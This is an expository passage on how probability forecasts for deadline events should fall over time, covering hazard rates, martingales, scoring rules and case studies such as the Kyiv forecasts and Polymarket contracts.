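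A third estimate came from asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If an area covered one third of the distance in ten years, it would need another twenty at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years. This is close to the 24-year forecast for every task and far from the 93-year forecast for every occupation. However, it applies to individual research areas, and machines could not do everything until the slowest area reached human-level performance.

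The date for occupations also depends more on the fitted curves. The fixed-years group gave no probabilities beyond 50 years, and its median answer for 50 years was only 10%. For most of these respondents, the gamma distribution therefore determines when the curve reaches 50%. It also requires the probability to reach 100% eventually. In Adamczewski's reproduction of this method, the combined curve for occupations reaches 50% in 2110 but 80% only in 2843. The 2843 date is weak evidence of what anyone expects that far ahead.

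Adamczewski recommends treating the questions about tasks and occupations as two framings of one question and giving their forecasts equal weight. The combined forecast is a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. One reason for combining them is that readers tend to pick the earlier result. Of seven academic works that cited either forecast, six mentioned only the one for tasks and one mentioned both.

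Combining them prevents that selection, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement. The 2073 date depends on weighting the two descriptions equally, and no argument about AI supports equal weights over unequal ones. If respondents thought the descriptions referred to different events, the combined curve isn't a forecast of either. If they thought both referred to the same event, 2073 is a compromise between incompatible answers.

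## Why a deadline forecast falls while nothing happens

In the running example, the forecast for year 4 drops from 35% to 28% after a year without the event. If the event happens during that year, the forecast rises to 100%, so its average over all possible futures stays at 35%. A forecast can therefore fall most of the time without having been too high at the start.

### The two branches

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 40% chance of happening within a year and assumes a constant hazard rate. The chance that the year passes without the event is 60%, so the chance that each half passes without it is the square root of 0.60, or 77.5%. That leaves a 22.5% chance that the event happens in the first six months. If it doesn't, six months remain at the same hazard rate, so the forecast for the original deadline falls to 22.5%.

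| First six months | Chance | Forecast afterwards | Chance × forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 22.5% | 100% | 22.5% |
| Nothing happens | 77.5% | 22.5% | 17.5% |
| Average over both | | | 40% |

The fall from 40% to 22.5% is *time decay*, a drop caused only by time passing without the event. The chance of this fall is better than three in four, but nobody can profit from it on average. A trader who sells a contract on the event for 40 cents, planning to buy it back after six months, makes 17.5 cents if nothing has happened and loses 60 cents if the event has occurred. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain and the loss are each 13.5 cents, so they cancel out.

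The hazard rate doesn't have to be constant. For any cumulative curve, any deadline $D$ and any earlier date $t$,

$$F(t) \times 1 \;+\; S(t) \times \frac{F(D) - F(t)}{S(t)} \;=\; F(D).$$

The fraction is the forecast after a quiet period, and its denominator cancels with the survival probability in front of it. The equation also holds if the forecaster learns something about the hazard rate from the quiet period, provided the original curve allowed for that.

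### A small fall every day and a rare jump

The same balance holds over any shorter period. While nothing has happened, the forecast at time $t$ is $p(t) = 1 - S(D)/S(t)$, and its slope is

$$p'(t) = -h(t)\,\bigl(1 - p(t)\bigr).$$

In a short step of length $\Delta$, the event happens with probability $h\Delta$ and the forecast rises by $1 - p$. Otherwise the forecast falls by about $h(1-p)\Delta$. The expected rise is $h\Delta(1-p)$, which cancels the fall as the steps shrink, so the forecast is a martingale.

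In the example, the hazard rate is 0.51 a year, or 0.14% a day. On the first day, the forecast has a 0.14% chance of jumping 60 percentage points, an average gain of 0.084 points. If nothing happens that day, the forecast falls by 0.084 points.

A martingale restricts the average change, but not how often the forecast rises or falls. This forecast falls nearly every day, and in 60% of cases it falls every day until the deadline. *ForesightFlow* (2026), which looks for insider trading on Polymarket, describes the price of a deadline contract the same way: without news, it can only fall until the event, when it jumps to 1.

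### The compensator

Survival analysis has a general tool for this balance. A *counting process*, $N(t)$, records how many times something has happened by time $t$. For a one-off event it is 0 until the event and 1 from then on. It can go up but never down, so it isn't a martingale. The *compensator* is the running total that one has to subtract to turn it into one. For a one-off event this is the accumulated hazard, which stops growing once the event has happened:

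$$\Lambda(t) = \int_0^{\min(t,\,T)} h(u)\,du.$$

This works like an insurance policy that pays 1 when the event happens and charges a continuous premium equal to the hazard rate until then. $N(t)$ is what the insurer has paid out so far, $\Lambda(t)$ is what the customer has paid in, and $M(t) = N(t) - \Lambda(t)$ is the customer's net gain. In the example, a customer who gets through the year without the event pays 0.51 in premiums and receives nothing, while a customer whose event comes after six months has paid 0.26 and receives 1. Over all customers, the average payout and the average total premium are both 0.40.

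In *Martingales in Survival Analysis*, Aalen, Andersen and colleagues (2010) trace this use of martingales to Odd Aalen's 1975 doctoral thesis. They stress that the fairness of $M$ follows from the definition of the hazard rate and is not an extra assumption.

The forecast can be built from this fair game. At every moment it changes by $1 - p$ times the change in $M$:

$$dp = (1 - p)\,dM.$$

While nothing happens, $M$ falls at the rate $h$ and the forecast falls at the rate $h(1-p)$. When the event happens, $M$ jumps by 1 and the forecast jumps by $1-p$, which takes it to 100%. So the forecast moves like the wealth of a customer who holds $1-p$ policies at each moment. A fair game stays fair if the player chooses stakes using only what has already happened, and Aalen and colleagues give the precise theorem.

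*The Statistical Compass* (2026) and other texts describe the compensator as the "predictable part" of a process, which can mislead. The process they mean is the count of events, which one can expect to rise. The forecast has no predictable part, because it already takes that expected rise into account.

### Looking only at open questions

Suppose a computer simulates 1,000 unrelated questions, each with a 40% chance of the event within a year at a constant hazard rate, and a perfect forecaster who knows that rate. Apart from random variation, the results are:

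| Month | Questions where the event has happened | Questions still open | Forecast for open questions | Average over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 120 | 880 | 32% | 40% |
| 6 | 225 | 775 | 22.5% | 40% |
| 9 | 318 | 682 | 12% | 40% |
| 12 | 400 | 600, which now resolve No | 0% | 40% |

The forecast for questions that are still open falls from 40% to 12% in nine months. Looking only at these questions can make the starting forecast seem much too high, because it leaves out the 318 questions that jumped to 100%. In any single run, the average over all 1,000 questions would differ from 40% by chance, typically by about one percentage point at month 6.

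Keeping only the questions that have resolved produces the opposite error. After six months, 225 questions have resolved, all Yes, so a forecaster who said 40% looks far too cautious. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found this problem in tests that ask language models about the past as if it were the future. They compare it to a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether we will find alien life before 2040. The traveller can only know the answer already if it is yes. One set of test questions, limited to those that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" Early resolution revealed the answer to at least 3.8% of the questions in that set and at least 10% in another.

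A fair test fixes the list of questions at the start and keeps all of them. Each question counts as 100% from the day the event happens, or as 0% once the deadline passes without it. You can then compare the average forecast on any date with the average at the start, even while many questions are still open. To score forecasts against outcomes, Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been checked by now. For a deadline question, that means waiting until the deadline.

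The selection can also distort more elaborate tests. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) uses the fact that, for a coherent forecaster, the squared changes in a forecast must on average add up to the fall in uncertainty, which is $p(1-p)$ for a yes-or-no question. If the forecaster in the example revises once, after six months, the figures are:

| First six months | Squared change | Fall in uncertainty |
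|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.360 | 0.240 |
| Nothing happens | 0.030 | 0.065 |
| Average, weighted by chance | 0.105 | 0.105 |

Someone who saw only the quiet cases would conclude that the forecaster reacts too little to news.

Market prices need a further correction. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) points out that a contract ties up the buyer's money until it settles, so even one that is almost certain to pay $1 trades below $1. The price then rises gradually as settlement approaches, even if nobody changes their mind.

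### Prices just before the event

Looking back only at events that happened is also misleading. Polymarket's contract on a US strike on Iran by 28 February 2026 traded near $0.60 on 30 January. According to Fan and colleagues, it had fallen to $0.07 on 27 February, the day before the strike. At a constant hazard rate, the passage of time alone would have lowered a 60% forecast to about 5% by then, though news may also have moved the price. Traders who think an event is likely but don't know the day should give it a low probability of happening before a deadline that is very close, so a low price just before the event isn't a sign of error.

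Fan and colleagues found this pattern across geopolitical events. One day before the event, the median price was $0.10 for contracts whose deadline was at most one day after the event, and $0.78 for those whose deadline was at least 90 days after it.

In *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, Nechepurenko (2026) tried to subtract time decay from such prices. The study covers 88 Polymarket deadline contracts that resolved Yes. It measures how far the price moved before the event, as a share of the distance from the opening price to $1. In the example above, a fall from 40% to 22.5% just before the event scores −17.5/60, or −0.29. The median score was negative in all six groups of contracts.

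For formal processes since 2024, such as Senate confirmations and antitrust reviews, subtracting the expected decay moved the median from −0.21 to −0.02, so waiting explains nearly all of the fall. For announcements, it moved the median only from −0.80 to −0.84, which makes sense because most were scheduled, and questions about a fixed date have no time decay. Something else pushed those prices down, but the group has only 14 contracts, and their event dates are uncertain. The sample also leaves out every contract that resolved No, so we don't know how often a similar collapse in price was followed by No and can't tell whether traders were too pessimistic.

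### The forecasts for Kyiv

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, forecasters on Metaculus gave Kyiv a 69% chance of falling by April. Two weeks later they gave it 14%. In *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander noted that the forecast had dropped almost every day and that Polymarket showed the same pattern. If a stock dropped for twenty days in a row, traders would start betting against it and the pattern would stop. Why didn't that happen here?

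Alexander considered several explanations. Russia might have had an unlikely series of independent setbacks, or each day might have added a little evidence that its army was weak. Forecasters might have been too slow to change their minds, or Ukrainian propaganda might have swayed them too much. On Metaculus, old forecasts might also have kept the average high, though this couldn't explain the prices on Polymarket.

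The commenter HouseAlwaysWins replied that a forecast of whether an iodine-131 nucleus will have decayed by 1 April would also fall steadily, unless the nucleus decayed and the forecast jumped to 100%. The commenter wrote that forecasts may have "story arcs" as long as the expected change is zero. Alexander added the reply to the post.

The comparison with a falling stock therefore fails. Betting against the forecast would have earned a small profit on most days, but risked a large loss if Kyiv fell. Accumulating evidence of Russian weakness does not fully explain the decline either. If forecasters had been sure that tomorrow would bring more of that evidence, they should have lowered their forecasts at once. A long run of mildly good news for Ukraine is compatible with coherent forecasts only if each day also carried a small chance of very bad news.

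But the reply doesn't show that time decay was large enough to explain the fall. At a constant hazard rate, a forecast of 69% with 32 days left becomes 48% with 18 days left, so waiting would account for only 21 of the 55 percentage points the forecast lost. *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) reports that the forecast dropped from 14% to 2% in the following week, whereas waiting alone would have taken it to about 9%. The iodine forecast would also fall mostly near the deadline. Iodine-131 has a half-life of about eight days, so the forecast would be 94% with 32 days left and still 79% with 18 days left.

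Time decay could explain the whole drop to 14% if forecasters had expected a quick assault. On 28 February, they would have needed to give a 64% chance that Kyiv would fall in the next two weeks and only a 5% chance that it would fall in the remaining 18 days. A probability for one deadline can't show whether they believed that, but forecasts made the same day for several deadlines could have. If they didn't believe it, the rest of the drop came from news or mistakes, and one war is too little evidence to separate the two.

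### The check on Metaculus

The dispute led to a test with more data. If forecasters are slow to update, a fall on one day should make a fall on the next day more likely. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tested this on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions by comparing each day's change in the median forecast with the next day's. Overall, it found the opposite, as rises tended to precede falls. The post attributes this to noise, because when few people are forecasting, a stray answer moves the median and later answers move it back. The questions with the most forecasts showed slight momentum, with a correlation of roughly 0.1 between one day's change and the next day's, but this disappeared over two days.

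This is mildly reassuring about Metaculus, but it doesn't settle whether deadline forecasts fall too slowly. The check combined deadline questions with other yes-or-no questions, and forecasts on many of those have no reason to fall over time. The result also depends on whether the data include the jump to 100% when the event happens. If a series stops before that jump, a perfect forecast shows only small daily falls, which look like momentum.

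Noise can also hide real slowness, and a daily correlation is a weak test for slow changes. Suppose half the forecasts drift up by 0.3 percentage points a day and half drift down by the same amount, on top of random daily changes of about two points. Over a month, each forecast drifts nine points in a predictable direction, but the correlation between one day's change and the next is only about 0.02.

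One reader of the post replied with the example of a ten-sided die rolled once a day. The chance of rolling at least one zero in ten days starts at 65%. If no zero comes up, it falls to 61% after one roll, 41% after five, 10% after nine and zero after ten. Ten rolls without a zero happen 35% of the time. The reader also gave an example of a price that rises. A company worth $100 a share agrees to a takeover at $200, and its price jumps to perhaps $170. The price then rises gradually towards $200 as the risk of the deal collapsing shrinks, or drops back if the deal does collapse.

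Another reply proved that coherent probabilities are martingales but their log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, generally are not. Suppose a forecast of 40% will soon move to either 80% or 20%. The move to 80% must have a one-third chance, and the move to 20% a two-thirds chance, for the average to stay at 40%. The log-odds start at −0.41 but average −0.46 after the move, so a test that used them would find a downward drift in a coherent forecast.

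### Predictable revision

A *predictable revision* is a change in one's own forecast that one could already expect on average:

$$E\left[\,p(t+\Delta) \mid \text{what the forecaster knows at } t\,\right] - p(t).$$

Averaging the later forecast over both possibilities, that the event has happened by then and that it hasn't, cancels out time decay but not a predictable revision. Suppose three forecasters all give a 40% chance that an event will happen within the year and a 22.5% chance that it will happen in the first six months. They differ in the forecast they will give at six months if it hasn't happened.

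| Forecast after six quiet months | Average over both branches | Predictable revision | Chance of the event in six months that would make it coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 53.5% | +13.5 points | 0% |
| 22.5% | 40% | none | 22.5% |
| 10% | 30.3% | −9.7 points | 33.3% |

The forecaster who stays at 40% has a predictable upward revision, despite looking steady, because the forecast can rise to 100% and never falls to offset that. The one who drops to 10% has a predictable downward revision. The last column is calculated as $(p - q)/(1 - q)$, where $p$ is today's forecast and $q$ is the forecast after a quiet period. A planned fall to 10% makes sense for someone who thinks the event has a one in three chance of happening in the first six months.

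A forecaster who notices a predictable revision must change either today's forecast or the later one. Someone who expects to lose patience and drop to 10% without good reason should plan to correct the later forecast.

Ordinary accuracy scores can miss predictable revisions. Regnier (2014), in *Efficient probability sequences*, calls a series of forecasts efficient if nobody could improve the latest forecast by using the earlier ones. The paper compares two invented forecasting systems that first give 60% or 40% and later give 80% or 20%. Both are perfectly calibrated at each stage, with Brier scores of 0.240 at first and 0.160 later. After a forecast of 60%, the later forecast averages 60% in the first system but 44% in the second, so anyone who knows the second system can expect a drop of 16 points. Using both of the second system's forecasts, instead of only the later one, could improve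 the later score from 0.160 to 0.149.

A perfect forecast on a deadline question can fall smoothly for months, so smoothness is a poor guide to whether such a forecast is efficient. Regnier quotes the economist William Nordhaus, who did use smoothness as a guide. He wrote that efficient forecasts look jagged and inefficient ones look smooth, because inefficient forecasters "let the news seep in slowly". Regnier's tests check whether the average revision is zero and whether one revision helps to predict the next. *Probability Forecasts Made at Multiple Lead Times* applies such tests to hurricane-wind and election forecasts and finds evidence that forecasters could improve both without new predictors.

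An outsider may be able to predict revisions that the forecaster can't. Suppose a forecaster says 40% for each of 1,000 questions and lowers the forecasts over time as that belief implies, but the true chance is 20%. Over the year, the average across all the questions falls from 40% to 20%, even with resolved questions included. The forecasts are consistent throughout, and the forecaster had no reason to expect the fall. So a drift that remains in a fair test shows that the forecasts were wrong on average, or unlucky, but not that they were incoherent.

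Checking for incoherence requires three numbers from the forecaster at the start: the chance of the event within a year, the chance within six months, and the chance the forecaster would give for the remaining six months if the first six passed without the event or any other news. Any two of these numbers determine the third.

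## How fast a forecast should fall before its deadline

A forecaster who gives an event a 40% chance of happening within a year can work out today what probability to give in three, six or nine months if the event has not happened and no other news has arrived. Plotted against time, these later forecasts form a *conditional prediction curve*. Someone who stopped reading the news today, but would still notice the event itself, should follow this curve until the deadline.

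If today is $s$, the deadline is $D$ and $S$ is the survival probability according to today's beliefs, the curve is

$$p_s(t) = P(T \le D \mid T > t,\ \text{what the forecaster knows at } s) = 1 - \frac{S(D)}{S(t)}.$$

The curve starts at today's forecast and never rises. Nothing else restricts it, so today's forecast alone does not determine how fast the curve should fall. When real news arrives, the forecaster makes a new forecast and starts a new curve from there.

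### Constant and changing hazard rates

With a constant hazard rate $\lambda$, the chance of no event in the remaining time is $e^{-\lambda(D-t)}$. Let $q$ be today's chance of no event before the deadline, so that $q = e^{-\lambda(D-s)}$. Solving for $\lambda$ and substituting gives

$$1 - p_s(t) = q^{(D-t)/(D-s)}.$$

The chance of no event in the time left is the original chance of no event raised to the power of the fraction of time remaining. A forecast of 90% for the coming year leaves a 10% chance of no event. With half the year left, that becomes the square root of 0.10, or 32%, so the forecast should be 68%.

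A common shortcut lowers the forecast in proportion to the time passed. *Decay Functions*, a blog post about building an AI forecasting bot, describes constant-hazard decay this way. The shortcut works for small probabilities. A forecast of 10% should fall to 5.1% by the halfway point, and the shortcut gives 5%. But it would cut the 90% forecast to 45% by then, which is far too low.

The *Weibull distribution* allows the hazard rate to rise or fall steadily. Its rate is $h(t) = b\,k\,t^{k-1}$, which rises if $k$ is above 1 and falls if $k$ is below 1. The accumulated hazard is $b\,t^k$, so the rule becomes

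$$1 - p_s(t) = q^{(D^k - t^k)/(D^k - s^k)}.$$

Time in this formula runs from the start of the process, such as the signing of a ceasefire, which may be long before the forecast. The table shows three paths for a 40% forecast made at the start of a one-year period.

| Months without the event | Front-loaded ($k = 1/3$) | Constant ($k = 1$) | Back-loaded ($k = 3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
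| 1 | 25% | 37% | 40% |
| 3 | 17% | 32% | 40% |
| 6 | 10% | 22.5% | 36% |
| 9 | 5% | 12% | 26% |
| 11 | 1% | 4% | 11% |

After six months without the event, the right forecast could be 10% or 36%, depending on when the forecaster originally expected the event. A forecaster can choose between these paths without an opinion about $k$, by saying today what the forecast would be at the halfway point if the event hadn't happened by then. An answer of 10% fits $k = 1/3$, and 36% fits $k = 3$. An answer of 40% fits no finite $k$, because it means that the event can't happen in the first half of the year.

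### Ceasefires, deals and counts

Ceasefires are most fragile in their first days and weeks. *Decay Functions* gives the example of a 40% chance that a ceasefire will collapse within a year, which might drop to 10% or lower if it holds for six months. A drop to 10% fits an initial forecast of a 33% chance of collapse in the first six months and a 7% chance in the second six, which is the front-loaded path in the table.

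Negotiators often wait until the last moment because holding out gives them more leverage. The same post uses a hypothetical 70% chance of a deal to raise the US debt ceiling, the legal limit on government borrowing, before a December deadline. It puts 10% of that probability in the first eleven months, 35% in the two weeks before the final day and 55% on the final day itself. With those figures, the forecast should still be 68% after eleven months without a deal, and 56% on the final morning.

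No Weibull curve fits this case well, because a smooth curve can't reproduce the effect of a deadline that forces people to act on a particular day. To put only a tenth of the probability in the first eleven months, $k$ would have to be about 32, and even then the forecast on the final morning would be 10% instead of 56%.

Forecasts also fall slowly at first if a count has to pass through intermediate values. In May 2021, the Federation of American Scientists estimated that India had 160 nuclear warheads. To reach 200, India would first have to reach 161, then 162, and so on, so it was much less likely to reach 200 in the next month than it might be in a single month two years later.

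Suppose an event requires three more steps, which happen at a constant average rate, and has a 40% chance of happening within a year. If six months pass without the event, a forecaster who doesn't know how many steps have happened should lower the forecast to 33%. One who does know should forecast 11% if no step has happened, 32% after one and 68% after two. The 33% is the average of these three forecasts, weighted by how likely each count is.

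Danger can also peak in the middle of the period. A scheduled military exercise may provide cover for an attack, in which case the forecast should drop quickly once the exercise ends. *Decay Functions* leaves this pattern out of its bot because an AI could too easily overreact to such events.

When several causes could bring about the same event, their hazard rates add up, and the total may be close to constant even if the parts are not. For example, suppose an ageing leader's risk of death starts at 2% a year and grows by about 10% a year, the risk of a coup over a recent war falls from 5% to 1% within two years, and all other risks of losing office stay at 3%. The chance of leaving office within eight years is then 42%. If the leader is still in office after four years, the forecast for the remaining four should be 23.6%, while a constant hazard rate gives 23.9%. The two forecasts never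 differ by more than about 1.2 percentage points during the eight years.

### Fixed dates and races between events

The extreme case of a back-loaded forecast is one about an event with a fixed date, such as a forecast of who will win an election. Nobody can win before election day, so the conditional prediction curve is flat until then.

For a question about whether A will happen before B, each quiet month removes an opportunity for A, which lowers the forecast, and an opportunity for B, which raises it. If $a$ and $b$ are the hazard rates of the two events and $p$ is the chance that A comes first, the forecast changes at the rate

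$$p'(t) = b\,p - a\,(1-p)$$

while neither happens. For the two volcanoes described earlier, with constant rates of 6% and 2%, the terms cancel at 75%. If the forecast is 50% while A's rate is 10% a year and B's is 20%, it rises by five percentage points a year. That forecaster must expect A to become more likely later, since with constant rates the answer would be 33%. Because the two rates can vary in any way over time, any smooth path between 0% and 100% is possible. A deadline question has no rival event to push the forecast up, so only the downward term remains.

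### When to expect a fall

A coherent forecaster expects a deadline forecast to fall only if the event doesn't happen. On average, the possible jump to 100% if it does happen offsets that fall. A rise can be more likely than a fall. At a constant hazard rate, an event with a 90% chance of happening within a year has a 68% chance of happening in the first six months, so the forecast will probably have risen to 100% by then.

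If the event does not happen, the forecast falls on average, but it can still rise along the way. In the example with three steps, a forecaster who has seen two of them happen by month six should have raised the forecast from 40% to 68%.

### Juan Guaidó's arrest

Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, asked whether the Venezuelan authorities would detain or arrest the opposition leader Juan Guaidó before 1 January 2021. The question opened about a year after his last arrest, on 13 January 2019. A simple way to set a path for such a forecast is *Laplace's rule*, which estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened so far. After $n$ periods without the event, the rule gives

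$$P(\text{at least one event in the next } m \text{ periods}) = \frac{m}{n + m + 1}.$$

After twelve quiet months, with twelve months left, this is 12/25, or 48%. Each further quiet month moves one month from $m$ to $n$, so the forecast drops by four percentage points a month and reaches 24% after six months. With a constant hazard rate, it would fall from 48% to 28% over the same period. The forecast falls faster under Laplace's rule because each quiet month also lowers the estimate of the underlying rate. The rule is sensitive to the starting point. Counting from just before the arrest instead of just after it would raise the first forecast from 48% to 72%.

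The actual forecast on Good Judgment Open fell in jumps, and more slowly than it would have under Laplace's rule. You would expect jumps if people revise their forecasts only when they happen to revisit a question. The fall may have been slow because forecasters neglected the passing time, but they may also have expected the danger to grow during the year, or received news that made an arrest more likely. We can't distinguish these explanations from one question.

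Forecasters who are unsure of the yearly chance of an event sometimes start with a range, such as 66% to 95%, and lower each end at its own constant hazard rate. After six months without the event, the range becomes 42% to 78%, with a midpoint of 60%. This method is convenient but not quite coherent, because it ignores that six months without the event are more likely at the lower rate. If the two ends were equally plausible at the start, the forecast should now be 52%.

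### Updating old forecasts automatically

Forecasting platforms mostly leave it to users to lower their forecasts as a deadline approaches. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* describes a button that resubmits an old forecast at its current value, and a way to sort questions by the age of the forecast. If someone forecasts a 40% chance at the start of the year that an event will happen by the end of it, and reaffirms that forecast halfway through, they double the implied hazard rate from 0.51 to 1.02 a year.

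Leaving an old forecast in place also affects the forecaster's score, because Metaculus averages scores over a question's lifetime, according to its *Scores FAQ*. For a yes-or-no question, the site's Baseline score is $100\,(1 + \log_2 p)$, where $p$ is the probability given to the actual outcome. If a year passes without the event, a forecaster who stays at 40% throughout averages 26 points, and one who follows the constant-hazard path averages 63. The forecaster who stays at 40% does better if the event happens. But if the hazard rate is constant, the lower forecast has the better expected score at every moment while the question is open.

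A platform could instead lower every forecast automatically until the forecaster returns to it. Forecasters would not have to make small adjustments every week, and the platform could combine forecasts of different ages more sensibly. For example, averaging a six-month-old forecast of 40% with a new one of 20% gives 30%, but if the platform first lowers the older forecast to 22.5%, the average is about 21%.

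One objection to lowering forecasts automatically is that someone who has been away for six months has also missed the news. The automatic forecast is still the best guess from what that person knew, so the missing news doesn't bias it, but it is less informed than a fresh forecast and should probably count for less. Another problem is that if the event has happened but nobody has resolved the question yet, the platform will keep lowering a forecast that should be 100%.

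The other main objection is that the platform may choose the wrong hazard shape. The bot in *Decay Functions* uses a language model to classify each question. Negotiations get a rising hazard rate, situations that become more stable with time get a falling one, and most other questions get a constant one. The post acknowledges that the model may miss hidden deadline pressure in some questions, and it gives no results on whether the adjustments improve accuracy.

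A constant rate can fit badly when one category contains different kinds of events. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) fitted one rate to each category of deadline contracts. Regulatory decisions had two typical waiting times, and the single rate matched neither. The paper suggests separating announcements from formal decisions.

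Its estimates are also biased because they use only contracts on events that happened. Suppose events occur at a constant rate, with a 40% chance of happening within a year. Those that happen within the year take 5.5 months on average. Treating that as the average wait for all events gives a rate more than four times too high. A platform that set its decay from such data would use a rate that implies an 89% chance within a year.

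More flexible hazard curves don't necessarily do better. *ForesightFlow* describes constant hazard as "a deliberately weak baseline" and proposes the Weibull distribution as a refinement. Fan and colleagues tested both on Polymarket's geopolitical deadline ladders by spreading the market's probability for the last deadline over time, either at a constant daily rate or with a Weibull curve fitted to other conflicts. The Weibull curve predicted the timing of events worse than the constant rate.

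The market's own prices for the earlier deadlines were only slightly better than the constant rate. They reduced the penalty for misjudged timing by 9%, with an uncertainty range from −7% to 26%. This suggests that a constant rate is a reasonable default when there is no specific reason to expect the event early or late, but the data came from only 45 groups of related conflicts, and the result may not hold for other subjects.

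### Scoring a forecast before the event

A forecast that changes over time needs to be scored at every moment, with the results added up. Forecasters then get the best expected score by giving their honest probability at each moment. If only the last forecast before a question resolved counted, a forecast made before the deadline would matter only if the event happened right after it. The best strategy would then be to say 100% until the last minute and switch to 0%.

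Forecasts with distant deadlines are also hard to score fairly before those deadlines. In 2008, the US Geological Survey published the chances of earthquakes in various parts of California over the next 30 years. In 2019, earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, where the agency had given less than a 10% chance of one above 6.7. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, uses this example to illustrate the bias from scoring only questions that have already resolved. If the agency had published a probability for each year, researchers could already score the years that have passed.

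Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *On the evaluation of time-to-event, survival time and first passage time forecasts*, develop a method for scoring such curves. If the event has not happened by the evaluation date $\tau$, they record its time as $\tau$. They cut off the forecast in the same way, moving all the probability after $\tau$ to $\tau$ itself. One of the resulting scores is

$$\int_0^{\tau} \bigl(\mathbb{1}\{T \le s\} - F(s)\bigr)^2\,ds,$$

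where $\mathbb{1}\{T \le s\}$ is 1 if the event has happened by $s$ and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score for a deadline at $s$, added up over every deadline until now. Lower is better.

In the running example, the forecast is 10% by year 1 and 35% by year 4, joined by straight lines. It scores 0.17 if the event has not happened by year 4, and 1.10 if the event happens at the end of year 2. A forecast of 0% throughout would score 0 in the first case and 2 in the second.

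A score is *proper* if honest forecasts have the best expected result. This one is proper because every deadline up to $\tau$ has a known answer by time $\tau$, and the honest probability has the best expected Brier score for each deadline. Probabilities for later deadlines don't affect the score, so forecasters can't improve it by distorting them.

Taggart and colleagues compared this with scoring only the events that had already happened. They simulated the lifetimes of 10,000 products and gave two forecasters the same information about each. One used it correctly, and the other expected products to fail too soon. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. When only those products were scored, the second forecaster did better, with 0.24 against 0.32 (lower is better). When all the products were included and their lifetimes were cut off at six months, the first forecaster did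 better, with 0.23 against 0.28.

Early scores can still rank imperfect forecasters differently than later scores do. Another simulated forecaster had detailed information but expected products to last too long, and a fourth had less information but used it correctly. The forecaster with more information scored better than the other at six months but worse at twelve.

The Australian Bureau of Meteorology's river forecasts show that the method works when most events never happen within the forecast period. Taggart and colleagues compared two of the Bureau's forecasting systems, using eight places in the Nepean–Hawkesbury catchment and 665 issue times. In more than 81% of cases, the river did not reach the minor flood level within the seven-day forecast period. The system with 12 simulations had a lower, and therefore better, average score than the one with 32, at 3.29 hours against 3.74 for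 minor floods and 0.62 against 0.82 for moderate ones. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference for minor floods was not significant when they scored only the range between the 25% and 75% dates.

They also forecast when the wind in Botany Bay, Sydney, would first exceed 15 knots during an 18-hour period. Windsurfers usually need at least that much wind, and small boats are unsafe above it. They used data from 2023 to turn a weather model's single predicted time into a range meant to contain the middle half of the probability. On the 2024 data, including days when the wind never got that strong, this reduced the average penalty from 6.02 hours to 2.66. Some of that gain came from giving a range at all, since the original forecasts gave one exact time with no uncertainty.

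The method does not work for means, although the team's earlier conference abstract, *When will it happen?* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2025), included them among the forecasts the method could score. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) extends the approach to cut-off dates that vary at random between cases. This extension requires the cut-off to be independent of the event time, given the information available for the forecast.

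A proper score can still encourage dishonest forecasts if forecasters have to wait for their reward. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, study payments made as soon as an event happens, or at a final date if it doesn't. A forecaster who values early payments more will care most about scoring well if the event comes soon. If $F$ is the honest curve and $r$ the forecaster's discount rate, the curve with the best expected discounted score is

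$$G(t) = F(t)\,\frac{E[e^{-rT} \mid T \le t]}{E[e^{-rT}]},$$

where $T$ is the final date if the event hasn't happened by then. This is never below the honest curve. Suppose an event has a constant hazard rate of 2% a year, the final date is 20 years away and the forecaster discounts the future at 5% a year. The honest probability for year 10 is 18%, but the forecaster does best by saying 31%.

Hoga and Lehmann also found strong evidence in data from a forecasting tournament that people respond to this incentive. Paying forecasters on dates fixed in advance, whether or not the event has happened, would remove the incentive, because the delay would no longer depend on the outcome. But forecasters would then have to wait for their reward even if the event happened early, and a payment in five years could reward only the first five years of the curve.

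## What continued non-occurrence teaches a forecaster

Each year without the event leaves less time before the deadline. If the forecaster knows the hazard rate, nothing else changes. If the rate is uncertain, or the event may be impossible, a year without the event is also evidence about the remaining years.

### A letter in a desk

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked people to imagine looking for an important letter. Your assistant puts letters in your desk 80% of the time and somewhere else 20% of the time. The desk has eight drawers, and a letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of them. You open some of the drawers, one by one, and don't find the letter. How likely is it now that the letter is in the desk, and how likely is it to be in the next drawer?

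Each drawer starts with a 10% chance, so you can picture ten equally likely places, eight in the desk and two elsewhere. An empty drawer removes one place and leaves the others equally likely. After $i$ empty drawers, $10-i$ places remain, and $8-i$ of them are drawers:

$$P(\text{in the desk}) = \frac{8-i}{10-i}, \qquad P(\text{in the next drawer}) = \frac{1}{10-i}.$$

Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. If the letter is in the desk, the chance that the first $i$ drawers are all empty is $(8-i)/8$, and if it is elsewhere, the chance is 1. Therefore

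$$P(\text{in the desk}) = \frac{0.8 \times \frac{8-i}{8}}{0.8 \times \frac{8-i}{8} + 0.2} = \frac{8-i}{10-i}.$$

Dividing this by the $8-i$ unopened drawers gives the chance for the next one.

| Empty drawers so far | In the desk | In the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
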